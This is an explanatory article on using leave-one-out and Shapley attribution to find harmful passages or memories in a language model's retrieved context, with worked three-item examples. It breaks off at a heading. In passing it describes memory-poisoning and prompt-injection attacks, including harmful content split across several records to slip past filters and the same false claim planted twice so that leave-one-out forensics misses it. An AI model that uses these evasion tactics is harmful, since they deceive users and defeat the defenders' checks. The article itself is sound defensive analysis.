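# Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution for finding harmful items in a retrieved context

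## What makes a retrieved item harmful, and how is its effect measured?

Leave-one-out attribution and Shapley attribution estimate how much each piece of text in a language model's input changed the model's output. Both delete text and run the model again. Leave-one-out deletes one piece at a time, while Shapley attribution averages the effect of a piece over many smaller selections of the text. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers have applied both methods to find which texts in a system's input led it to a wrong answer.

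Those texts usually come from retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, the input from which the model writes its answer. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many sessions, use much the same mechanism as a memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that writes to its store after each session, searches the store before the next one, and puts what it finds in front of the user's request. The retrieved passages or records make up the context, and each one is an item that can be kept or left out whole.

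### How harmful items get in

Most retrievers rank by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever then scores a stored text m against a query q by the cosine of the angle between their vectors e:

score(q, m) = (e_q · e_m) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_m‖)

The K highest-scoring texts go into the context. In the standard agent memory that *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes, each record pairs a past query with its solution. A record's score depends on how the new query compares with the old one, not on whether the old solution was correct.

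So similarity to the query and usefulness to the answer can come apart, and they do so in both directions. Sometimes the retriever misses the item that matters. A user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe; macarons contain almond flour, but the request never mentions nuts. On 125 tasks of this type, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jetriever*, found that keyword search ranked the needed exchange first, out of 241, only 1.6% of the time, and a small embedding model never did. (The tasks deliberately avoid shared wording. Where query and memory do share words, similarity search works well.)

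Attribution is concerned with the opposite error, in which an item ranks high and spoils the answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, with instructions to abstain if the answer was missing. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. Irrelevant passages that the retriever had ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's top results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both models rank highly probably resembles an answer quite closely, which would explain this result.

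A retriever with no minimum similarity returns K items even when nothing in the store is relevant, as *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of planted agent memories, points out. Setting a minimum is the obvious remedy, but it can also hurt performance on tasks that need memory. In *PersistBench* (2026), a threshold of 0.6 completely stopped models from carrying memories over into unrelated subjects, but they failed on 94 to 100% of the tasks where a memory should have helped.

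Some harmful items are outdated. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, wrote questions about facts that had changed between snapshots of Wikipedia, then let a search engine return both old and new versions of the articles. The prompt gave the dates and told the model to prefer the latest information, but an outdated passage still cut the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%, even when the current passage was also in the context. Other items were never meant as information, such as the Reddit joke that led Google's AI Overviews to suggest adding glue to pizza sauce (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *TracLLM*). Still others are attacks. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. The agent stores the false preference and applies it to every later invoice.

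Items like these can make a model perform worse than it would with no retrieval. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that corrupts a document collection in controlled ways, reports that one model's score fell to 27% on factually corrupted documents, well below its score without retrieval.

### Comparing the answer with and without an item

To say that an item did harm is to compare two answers, one with the item in the context and one without. The comparison needs some notation. A coalition S is any subset of the n retrieved items, including the empty set and the full set; to test a coalition, one builds the prompt from those items only. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to the model's output on that prompt. For an item i that is not in S, the difference

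v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

is the marginal contribution of i to S. Each item has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other items, and nothing forces them to agree. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ in which of these differences they use.

The retrieved set has to stay fixed during the tests. If we deleted an item from the store and ran the search again, a top-K retriever would fill the empty slot with the next item on its list, and any change in the answer would combine the effects of removing one item and adding another. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system for clearing harmful memories out of an agent's context, therefore freezes the retrieved set first and builds every coalition from it without calling the retriever again.

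Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution define harmfulness for a particular query, retrieved set, model and value function, and changing any of these can change whether an item is harmful. For example, an article that names the previous president can mislead a model asked "Who is the president?" but supplies the answer to "Who was president before?" The other retrieved items matter because they can supply information an item lacks or repeat what it says.

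A passage's effect also depends on the model. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, one passage described the claim that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. Yet across many passages, the scores of different models correlated strongly, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. Models largely agree on which passages are worse, but differ in how distracting a passage must be to change their answer. Larger models are still affected. When the prompt also contained the correct passage, a strongly distracting one cut accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models, including about 6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

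### Grading the answer, or explaining a bad one

The choice of value function decides what the sign of a score means. The more direct choice is to grade the answer for correctness, as *MeClear* does:

v(S) = E[r(y)], with y drawn from p(y | q, S)

The model generates the answer y from the query q and the coalition S, and r(y) is the answer's grade, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. The formula takes an expected value, E, because the model samples its words and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In practice, one runs the model once or a few times and averages the grades. A harmful item lowers the grade, so its marginal contribution is negative. Below, v has this meaning unless the text states otherwise.

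The difficult part is grading the answer, which requires either a reference answer or a judge, usually another language model. A poor grader distorts every score computed from its grades. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether each answer implied the reference, and an embedding model to measure how similar the two were. Similarity was 0.87 to 0.88 on a biomedical dataset whose reference answers are full sentences, but only 0.38 to 0.42 on Natural Questions, whose references are often a word or two. The two checks showed conflicting trends, and the paper warns that similarity can be a misleading measure of factual accuracy.

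A scale from 0 to 1 also gives "I don't know" and a false answer the same grade of 0, so an item that causes one looks as harmful as an item that causes the other. Ouyang and colleagues grade a correct answer 1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1. On their scale, an item that changes a correct answer to "I don't know" lowers the grade by one point, and an item that changes it to a false answer lowers the grade by two.

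The other value function takes an output O that the system has already produced and measures its probability under each coalition. Wang and colleagues use it for forensic work after an attack, to find the texts responsible for an output the system should not have produced. The signs now reverse, because an item that made the bad output more likely has a positive marginal contribution, and the highest scores point to the harmful items. This method needs no reference answer, but someone must already have decided that O was bad, since high scores for a good answer would point to the items that supported it.

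Computing the probability of a whole response takes one extra idea. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write the response as a sequence of tokens o₁, o₂, …, o_T. Nematov and colleagues set v(S) to the logarithm of its probability, the log-likelihood:

v(S) = log P(O | q, S) = Σₜ log P(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, q, S)

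The model scores a fixed response instead of generating its own, a method called teacher forcing. The prompt contains the query and the coalition, and the response follows it. At each position t, the calculation takes the probability that the model gives to the token oₜ given the earlier response tokens, even if the model would have written something else by then. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities.

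For example, suppose a model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 when a certain item is in the context. The response then has probability 0.4 and a log-likelihood of about −0.92. Without the item, the token probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, so the response has probability 0.08 and a log-likelihood of about −2.53. The item's marginal contribution is the difference, +1.61. Scores depend only on differences between log-likelihoods, so it doesn't matter that the log-likelihoods themselves can never exceed zero.

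This method avoids the judge and the randomness of sampling, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, and it measures support for one exact wording. A coalition that leads the model to the same false claim in different words may get a low value. When the probability of the bad output falls, the model may have switched to a different error rather than recovered.

### Direct, redundant and joint harm

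A correctness grade lets us distinguish three kinds of harm. In direct harm, one item alone spoils the answer. In redundant harm, the context contains two or more items that would each spoil the answer alone. In joint harm, items that are harmless alone spoil the answer together. For two suspect items F1 and F2 and a context that otherwise yields a correct answer, we can tell these cases apart by grading the answer with neither item, only F1, only F2, and both.

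| Kind of harm | v, other items only | v, with F1 | v, with F2 | v, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (F1 harmful, F2 harmless) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

F1 has the same effect in the first two rows as long as F2 is absent. Its harm becomes redundant when the context also contains a second item that would do the same damage.

The same patterns occur among texts that support an output, whether the output is good or bad. Wang and colleagues describe a context containing a news item that gives a television series' release date and an injected instruction to print the same date. Either text alone is enough to produce the output. In another example, the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie, and neither supports the conclusion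 alone. Attackers can exploit this second pattern. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built test cases that split harmful content across several records, each plausible by itself, which mislead the agent only when it retrieves and combines them. Filters that checked records before storage suppressed single harmful records fairly well but did not reliably suppress the split ones.

In the *MeClear* experiments, Yang and colleagues used conditions like those in the table to decide which planted errors to count as harmful. They first required the clean context to give the right answer in two trials out of two. A redundant pair then had to keep the answer wrong when either item was left in alone, and a joint pair had to make the answer wrong only when both items were present. Of 7,986 proposed injections, 1,178 passed the checks. Most of the proposed errors did not affect the answer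 in the way their kind requires, so a false statement in the context does not by itself count as a harmful item.

### An example with three items

One of the *MeClear* cases involves a question about the month in which a man named John was in Italy. The answer is December 2023, and the two planted items are paraphrases of each other that both put the trip in January 2023. A simplified version of it will serve as the running example. The context holds three items. G gives the right date, while F1 and F2 both give the same wrong one. The model answers correctly if it receives G without F1 or F2. It gives the wrong date whenever F1 or F2 is present, and with an empty context it gives no date. (The real case was less clean: with one or both planted items in the context, the value fell to 0.5 and not to 0.)

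Three items form 2³ = 8 coalitions. The third column shows v, the correctness grade, and the last column shows the other type of value function, the probability of the wrong date.

| Coalition | Model's answer | v (correctness) | Probability of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| no items | no date | 0 | 0 |
| G | right date | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| F2 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| G, F1 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |
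| G, F2 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| F1, F2 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |
| G, F1, F2 | wrong date | 0 | 1 |

Comparing pairs of rows shows F1's marginal contributions to v. Adding F1 to G alone lowers v from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. Adding it to the empty context, to F2, or to G and F2 together leaves v unchanged. G contributes +1 to the empty context and 0 to every other coalition. In the last column, F1 contributes +1 to G instead of −1, and it also contributes +1 to the empty context. G contributes 0 everywhere in that column because it never changes the likelihood of the wrong date.

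Only one of the eight coalitions has v = 1, and it is two deletions away from the full context. Leave-one-out removes only one item from the full context, so it never tests that coalition, while the Shapley value also includes the smaller coalitions.

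## How does leave-one-out score an item, and why can it miss one that matters?

Leave-one-out starts from the context that produced the answer. Write N for the full set of n retrieved items. We run the model on the question with all of N in the prompt and record the value v(N). Then we take out item 1, run the model again on the same question, and record the new value. Item 1 goes back in, item 2 comes out, and so on until we have tried the context without each item in turn. The leave-one-out effect of item i is

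d_i = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

where N \ {i} means all the items except i. This is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition of all the other items.

When v is a correctness grade, a negative score means that the answer improved when the item was removed, so the item was harmful in that context, and a positive score means that the answer got worse. A score near zero means that removing the item made no clear difference. In *MeClear*, Yang and colleagues treat a score below −0.05 as evidence of harm, a score above 0.05 as evidence of benefit, and anything in between as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is the right label because several different situations produce a score near zero, and in some of them the item is harmful.

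The leave-one-out score shows whether the answer would have been better or worse if one item had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. That is what someone needs to know before deleting a single item, but it gives no information about deleting two. Leave-one-out measures only one of each item's 16 marginal contributions in a five-item context, and one of 524,288 in a twenty-item context.

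### What the scores cost, and how to get them cheaply

A full set of scores takes n + 1 runs, one with everything in the context and n with one item missing. If v is the log-likelihood of a fixed response, each run is a single forward pass, one reading of the prompt and the response. A pass takes less computation than generating a new response, but each of the n passes with an item missing reads the other n − 1 items, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of items. According to Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, scoring every piece of a long context can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response. Their system combines several ways of approximating the scores.

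Leave-one-out repeats much of the same computation. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If item 7 is removed, the results for items 1 to 6 are the same as in the full run, so the program can store and reuse them. On average this skips half of the items, which in theory doubles the speed. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with the scores unchanged except for small rounding errors.

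If the context has a hierarchy, such as paragraphs made up of sentences, one can delete whole paragraphs first and then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. For example, keeping the top fifth of ten paragraphs leaves two to search. This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

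A smaller model can also do the scoring by computing how probable the large model's answer is with and without each item. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88. To recover some accuracy, the large model can rescore a shortlist chosen by the small one. A ten-sentence shortlist from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sentences that stood out in the large model's own scores.

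Combinations of these methods ran up to 300 times faster than the exact calculation, and about 30 times faster than the model took to generate its response. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy mainly by whether an approximation ranked the same pieces of text highest as exact leave-one-out did. The approximations did better on that test than the other attribution methods they tried, which included attention weights and text similarity. But a good approximation also reproduces the errors of exact leave-one-out, so a harmful item with an exact score of zero will still score close to zero.

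The speed-ups also apply to the likelihood of a fixed response. Grading correctness requires a new answer for every context, and letting a small model write those answers in place of the large one would be risky. For example, the song passage that Amiraz and colleagues tested would have looked harmful on their small model, although it hardly affected the large one.

### How a second copy hides the first

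Without F2, the context in the running example holds only G, which gives the right date, and F1, which gives a wrong one. The model answers with the wrong date, so v(N) = 0. Removing F1 makes the answer correct, so F1 scores 0 − 1 = −1, which correctly identifies it as the harmful item. Removing G leaves the answer wrong, so G scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Adding F2, the paraphrase of F1, leaves the value of the full context at 0. Every context with one item missing also has a value of 0, because the model gives the wrong date when given G and F2, G and F1, or F1 and F2.

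| Items in the context | v(N) | Score of G | Score of F1 | Score of F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, F1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | (absent) |
| G, F1, F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 contains the same text in both rows. The harm is still there, since deleting F1 and F2 together would raise the grade from 0 to 1. But deleting only one leaves the other, which is enough to produce the wrong date.

G also scores 0, although it is the only item with the right date. Removing it does no harm because the answer is already wrong. So the scores don't separate the useful item from the two harmful ones. Deleting every item with a negative score would remove nothing, and deleting every item without a positive score would remove the whole context.

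We could delete one item anyway and score the rest again. If we happen to choose F1, G and F2 remain, and F2 now scores −1. But we can't tell from the original scores whether to delete F1 or G, and if we delete G first, no later deletion can bring the right date back. Measuring the probability of the wrong date instead of correctness doesn't help either, because that probability is 1 both in the full context and after any single deletion, so all three scores are again 0.

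The real case behind this example was similar. The second planted item didn't lower the grade any further than the first, so leave-one-out flagged neither and the grade stayed at 0.5. In another case from Yang and colleagues, the question concerns an effect on a man's songs, and both planted items give the same wrong description. Leave-one-out flagged a harmless background item instead. Deleting it left the grade at 0.10, and the answer was still wrong. Yang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but the problem was general. Acting on the leave-one-out scores restored the right answer for only 6.3% of 285 redundant pairs.

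### The redundant-harm theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two items are perfect substitutes in the harm they do. Suppose that for every coalition S,

v(S) = u(S \ {i, j}) − Δ · 1[S contains i or j]

Here u is the value that the other items in S would produce without i and j, and the positive number Δ is the size of the harm. The last factor is 1 if S contains at least one of the two items and 0 if it contains neither, so the penalty is Δ whether S contains one or both. By the theorem, d_i = d_j = 0 if both items are in the context.

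The proof takes three lines. Let U = u(N \ {i, j}), the value of the context with both items removed.

- The full context contains both items, so v(N) = U − Δ.
- The context without i still contains j, so v(N \ {i}) = U − Δ.
- Subtracting gives d_i = (U − Δ) − (U − Δ) = 0, and exchanging i and j gives d_j = 0.

(The theorem has a second half, in which both items get a negative Shapley value.)

The same argument holds for any group of r substitutes, where r is at least 2. The penalty applies as long as S contains at least one of the r items. Deleting one item always leaves at least one other, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. We could delete any r − 1 of them without changing the value. Testing every pair of items would therefore expose two copies but miss three, and the number of tests grows quickly with group size, from 190 pairs to 1,140 triples for twenty items.

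The formula is an idealization that the running example doesn't fit exactly. With an empty context, the model gives no date and the grade is already 0, so adding F1 can't lower it by another point. The leave-one-out scores are still 0, because the proof uses only the full context and the contexts with one item missing. If those all have the same value, every leave-one-out score is 0, regardless of the values of smaller coalitions.

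Real substitutes may also overlap only partly, which makes their scores small instead of zero. Suppose the probability of the wrong date is 0.01 with G alone, 0.90 with one paraphrase added, and 0.99 with both. Deleting F1 from the full context lowers the log-likelihood of the wrong date by ln 0.99 − ln 0.90, or about 0.1. Without F2, deleting F1 would lower it by ln 0.90 − ln 0.01, or about 4.5. Leave-one-out measures only what an item adds to the effect of its substitutes. Wang and colleagues raise this as a limitation for forensic work, where the investigator looks for large drops in the probability of the bad output. An attacker can make both drops small by planting the same false claim twice.

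Deleting larger blocks of text helps if the copies are in the same block. When two false sentences are in the same paragraph, each sentence scores 0 but the paragraph scores −Δ. When they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and a hierarchical search like the one Liu and colleagues use may discard both paragraphs before testing their sentences. The high correlation they found between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores suggests that redundancy within a paragraph had little effect on HotpotQA. It doesn't rule out redundancy between paragraphs, which would reduce both kinds of score.

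Redundancy hides useful items in the same way. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, describe an investment process with two optional features, either of which delivers the full performance without the other, so leave-one-out scores both 0. They also simulated a stock-trading strategy with seven features and found that leave-one-out mostly underestimated what each one contributed, because removing one made little difference while the other six remained. In a retrieved context, two passages that both state the right answer would both score 0, and deleting both because of those scores could lose the answer, even though deleting either one alone is safe.

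### Other causes of a score near zero

The simplest and probably most common reason an item scores zero is that it didn't affect the response. Liu and colleagues note earlier findings that only a few pieces of a context significantly influence the response in tasks such as summarization and question answering. So most items in a long context will score near zero whether or not any of them is redundant. Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that a harmful item can score zero, but they warn that this is no reason to suspect every item that does.

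Leave-one-out can also miss a harmful item when the answer has already failed, because a grade of 0 can't fall any further. If the context contains only F1, for example, the grade is 0 with or without it, so F1 scores 0. It would score −1 on the scale that Ouyang and colleagues use, which penalizes false answers.

This floor allows harmful items to hide each other even if they have nothing in common. One passage might give a wrong date while another tells the model to refuse the question. Either one alone is enough to bring the grade down to 0, so each scores 0 when both are present. The floor also makes a score of 0 harder to interpret. In the real case about John's trip, the grade stopped at 0.5, so the second item could have lowered it further but didn't. In another *MeClear* case, about some dogs' reaction to snow, a single planted item already took the grade to 0, so the grades alone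 can't show whether the second item made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) make a related criticism in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. When an answer is graded only as right or wrong, leave-one-out can label an item only as critical or irrelevant. A finer measure, such as the log-likelihood of the correct answer, can change even when the answer is wrong both with and without the item. But it won't reveal an item whose effect a substitute fully reproduces.

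The remaining cause is sampling noise. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time whether or not an irrelevant item is in the context, and we grade two answers with the item and two without it. The two average grades will differ in about 58% of such tests. In half of those, or 29% of all tests, the item gets a score of −0.5 or −1 and looks harmful. A tolerance of 0.05 doesn't prevent this, because the smallest nonzero difference between the averages is 0.5.

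Noise can also hide a real effect. An item that lowers the success rate from 70% to 60% does harm that matters over many queries. But we would need about 180 runs with the item and 180 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.05, half the size of the effect. With only a few runs, such an item is quite likely to score 0.

More runs will reduce the noise, and a finer grade may show an effect below the floor. Neither will expose redundant harm, because the value really is the same with and without the item. To find redundant harm, we have to delete several items at once.

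### Joint harm counts twice

Leave-one-out does much better when items do harm only in combination. Suppose the penalty Δ applies only if S contains both i and j. The full context then has the value U − Δ. Deleting i breaks the combination and restores the value to U, so

d_i = (U − Δ) − U = −Δ

and d_j = −Δ by the same argument. Both items get the full penalty as their score. In principle this makes leave-one-out a good test for split attacks like those of Gao and colleagues, because it tests each record in the presence of the others.

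The two scores add up to −2Δ, although deleting both items would raise the value by only Δ. If r items must all be present to cause the harm, the scores add up to −rΔ. Leave-one-out therefore lacks the property that Moehle and colleagues call full attribution, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the value with everything included and the value with nothing included. Leave-one-out can miss that total in either direction. It gives two redundant items scores that sum to 0, although together they lower the value by Δ, and it counts the loss from two joint items twice.

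The double count matters when we delete items. Removing either item repairs the answer, so a rule that removes every item with a negative score removes one too many. Since each item is harmless without the other, the extra one may well be true and useful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, leave-one-out never returned exactly the planted pair in a joint case. We would not expect this from the arithmetic above.

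Even in theory, leave-one-out can detect a harmful combination only if every record in it is necessary. If any two of three records are enough to mislead the model, deleting one leaves two that still mislead it, so all three score 0. The harm is joint, since no record can cause it alone, but also redundant, since the model can be misled without any particular record.

### The same problem in law and philosophy

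The law has long had this difficulty with causation. Under the dominant legal test, the but-for test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law*). Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough. Neither fire passes the test, yet the law uniformly rejects the conclusion that neither was a cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. One proposed replacement, the NESS test, counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. F1 passes this test in the running example because G and F1 together are enough to produce the wrong date, and G alone is not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a way to assign degrees of responsibility. An event's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest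 number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has responsibility 1, because changing any of them would reverse the result. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. By the same formula, each of r redundant items has responsibility 1/r, and each item in a joint pair has responsibility 1. On this view, both joint items can be fully responsible, and the double count is a defect only if we want shares that add up to the total harm.

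### How leave-one-out differs from the Shapley value

To see how the two scores are related, imagine adding the items to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and recording how much v changes when item i goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orderings. Item i comes last in 1/n of the orderings, and in those the change is exactly d_i, because all the other items are already there. Let m_i be the average change in the orderings where i comes earlier. Then

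Shapley value of i = (1/n) · d_i + ((n − 1)/n) · m_i

In a context of five items, the leave-one-out effect makes up one fifth of the average.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky separate the sum into the same two parts to prove that leave-one-out scores can't equal Shapley values, assuming that the part from the other orderings isn't zero. Read literally, that claim is too strong. In what Moehle and colleagues call the additive case, each item changes the value by the same amount no matter which others are present, so m_i and the Shapley value both equal d_i.

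The scores differ exactly when m_i differs from d_i, which can happen only if an item's effect depends on which other items are in the context. Redundant and joint harm both involve this dependence. In the running example, d_i is 0 for F1, but m_i includes the contribution of −1 that F1 makes when only G is already in the context. F1's other contributions are all 0, so its Shapley value is negative.

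## How does the Shapley value score the same items?

To compute Shapley values for the running example, we build the context one item at a time, in every possible order, and average the changes that each item makes. Take the order F1, G, F2. When G goes in, F1 is already there, so {F1} is the predecessor coalition of G, and the change in the grade is G's marginal contribution to that coalition. With n items there are n! orderings, and the formula is

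φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

where the sum runs over all orderings π, and Pᵢ(π) is the predecessor coalition of item i in π.

Three items have six orderings. Using the same correctness grades as before, the changes are:

| Ordering | Change when G goes in | Change when F1 goes in | Change when F2 goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, F1, F2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| G, F2, F1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| F1, G, F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
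| F1, F2, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2, G, F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2, F1, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

If G goes in first, the model gives the right date until the next item goes in. If F1 or F2 goes in first, the model never gives the right date, so no later item changes the grade. The Shapley value is therefore positive for G, which has the right date, and negative for F1 and F2, which have the wrong one. Leave-one-out scored all three items 0.

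### From orderings to coalitions

Many orderings repeat the same comparison, so we can group them by predecessor coalition. Fix an item i and a coalition S of the other items. For S to be the predecessor coalition of i, the |S| items in S must come first, in any of |S|! orders, then i, then the remaining n − |S| − 1 items in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the number of such orderings by n! gives the weight of S:

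φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i. F1's only nonzero marginal contribution is the −1 it makes to {G}. The weight of {G} is 1! · 1! / 3! = 1/6, which gives −1/6 again.

In the formula, the leave-one-out term, where S = N \ {i}, has weight (n − 1)! · 0! / n! = 1/n. The term for the empty coalition also has weight 1/n. It compares the single-text score of i, which is the value when i is the only item in the context, with the value of an empty context. Coalitions of intermediate size have much smaller individual weights, but there are more of them, and the weights for each size add up to 1/n. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the Shapley value as a plain average of n means, each of which is the mean marginal contribution of i to coalitions of one size, from 0 to n − 1.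 Leave-one-out uses only the mean for size n − 1. In a twenty-item context, the leave-one-out comparison has a weight of 1/20, while any single coalition of ten other items has a weight of about one in 1.8 million.

An ordering sets the sequence in which items join the coalition, but it need not change their positions in the prompt. The orderings G, F1, F2 and F1, G, F2 both pass through the coalition {G, F1}, and the model can receive the same prompt for it both times. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), for example, lists documents in the prompt from most to least relevant, although its Shapley average runs over all permutations. If the items' positions changed with the ordering, v would depend on a sequence instead of a set, and the coalition formula would no longer apply.

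Position does affect models, though. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) developed a way to divide credit among the sources behind a search engine's generated answer. They tested it on 30 questions that each had exactly two relevant sources, and measured the overlap between the top-scoring sources and the relevant ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. They now shuffle the sources before each model call so that no source always gets the best place, but this adds some randomness to the values.

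### Redundant harm

The substitutes i and j each have a Shapley value of −Δ/2, by the second half of Yang and colleagues' redundant-harm theorem.

This holds because the penalty takes effect once in any ordering, when the first of the two items is added. If i comes before j, then i contributes −Δ and j contributes 0. If j comes first, the contributions are swapped. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so both items average −Δ/2. With r interchangeable items, each comes first among the r in 1/r of the orderings, so each scores −Δ/r. The r scores always add up to −Δ, but each one gets closer to zero as r grows.

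In the running example Δ would be 1, but F1 and F2 each score −1/6 rather than −1/2 because the example doesn't fit the theorem exactly. Without G the grade is already 0, so F1 can lower it only after G has been added. F1 must also come before F2, and only one of the six orderings meets both conditions.

Suppose instead that the model gives the right date even with an empty context. Then v is 1 for the empty context and for G alone, and 0 whenever F1 or F2 is present. This case fits the theorem exactly, and F1 and F2 now score −1/2 each. G scores 0 because the model can give the right date without it. The leave-one-out scores are still 0.

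Shapley values also depend on the grading scale. If a false answer counts as −1, as it does for Ouyang and colleagues, adding F1 to an empty context lowers the grade, and F1 and F2 score −2/3 each in the original example. The size of an item's Shapley value therefore doesn't predict the effect of deleting it. On the 0-to-1 scale, deleting F1 alone gains nothing and deleting F1 and F2 together gains a full point, but the Shapley value of each has a size of 1/6.

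The real case about John's trip follows the same pattern. Yang and colleagues estimated its Shapley values from 16 random orderings and got −0.094 for one paraphrase and −0.219 for the other. Both are below their cutoff of −0.05, so their system removed the two items, and the grade rose from 0.5 to 1. Since the planted items lowered the grade by half a point, each value would be −0.25 according to the theorem, or −0.08 according to the three-item example with a half-point penalty. The estimates lie between these two values. The grades were the same with either paraphrase alone, so the gap between the estimates may be mostly due to the small sample.

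### Joint harm

In the joint-harm case, J1 and J2 replace F1 and F2. The grade is 1 if the context contains G but not both J items, and 0 otherwise. J1 lowers the grade by 1 only when G and J2 are already there, which happens in two of the six orderings, so J1 scores −1/3. J2 scores the same. G raises the grade by 1 unless both J items come before it, so it contributes +1 in four of the six orderings and scores 2/3.

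Leave-one-out gives J1 and J2 the full −1 each. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, introduces the subject with a similar case that has a gain instead of a loss. A group earns 1 if every member takes part and nothing otherwise. The group would lose 1 if any member left, but it can't pay each member 1 because it has only 1 to divide. The Shapley value splits the sum equally. When r items must all be present to lower the value by Δ, the last one added causes the whole loss. Each item comes last among the r in 1/r of the orderings, so each scores −Δ/r.

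This is the same score that r redundant items get. So if two items each have a Shapley value of −Δ/2, we can't tell from those values whether the harm is redundant or joint. The difference matters because removing the harm takes two deletions for a redundant pair and one for a joint pair. We can distinguish them by the leave-one-out effect of each item, which is 0 for a redundant pair and −Δ for a joint pair. Halpern's degrees of responsibility, described earlier, match the Shapley shares for redundant items (1/r each) and leave-one-out for joint items (1 each).

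Yang and colleagues also compute an interaction score for each pair of items. For a coalition S that contains neither i nor j, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

They average it over orderings, where S is the set of items that come before both i and j. The result is positive if the two items do less damage together than their separate effects would suggest, and negative if they do more. The next table lists all the scores together. The direct case includes a third item H, which never affects the answer, to keep the contexts the same size.

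| Kind of harm | Items | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Interaction of the last two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | G, F1, H | 0, −1, 0 | 1/2, −1/2, 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | G, F1, F2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, −1/6, −1/6 | +1/3 |
| Joint | G, J1, J2 | 0, −1, −1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 |

In all three contexts, the Shapley value is negative for every harmful item, positive for G and never negative for a harmless item. Leave-one-out gives the harmful items the correct sign in two rows and never gives G a positive score. In these small examples, the Shapley value helps mainly in the redundant row. In the direct row, leave-one-out gives the clearer signal, and its score equals the improvement from deleting F1. Yang and colleagues use the interaction score only to describe the case, not to choose what their system removes.

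### Four axioms

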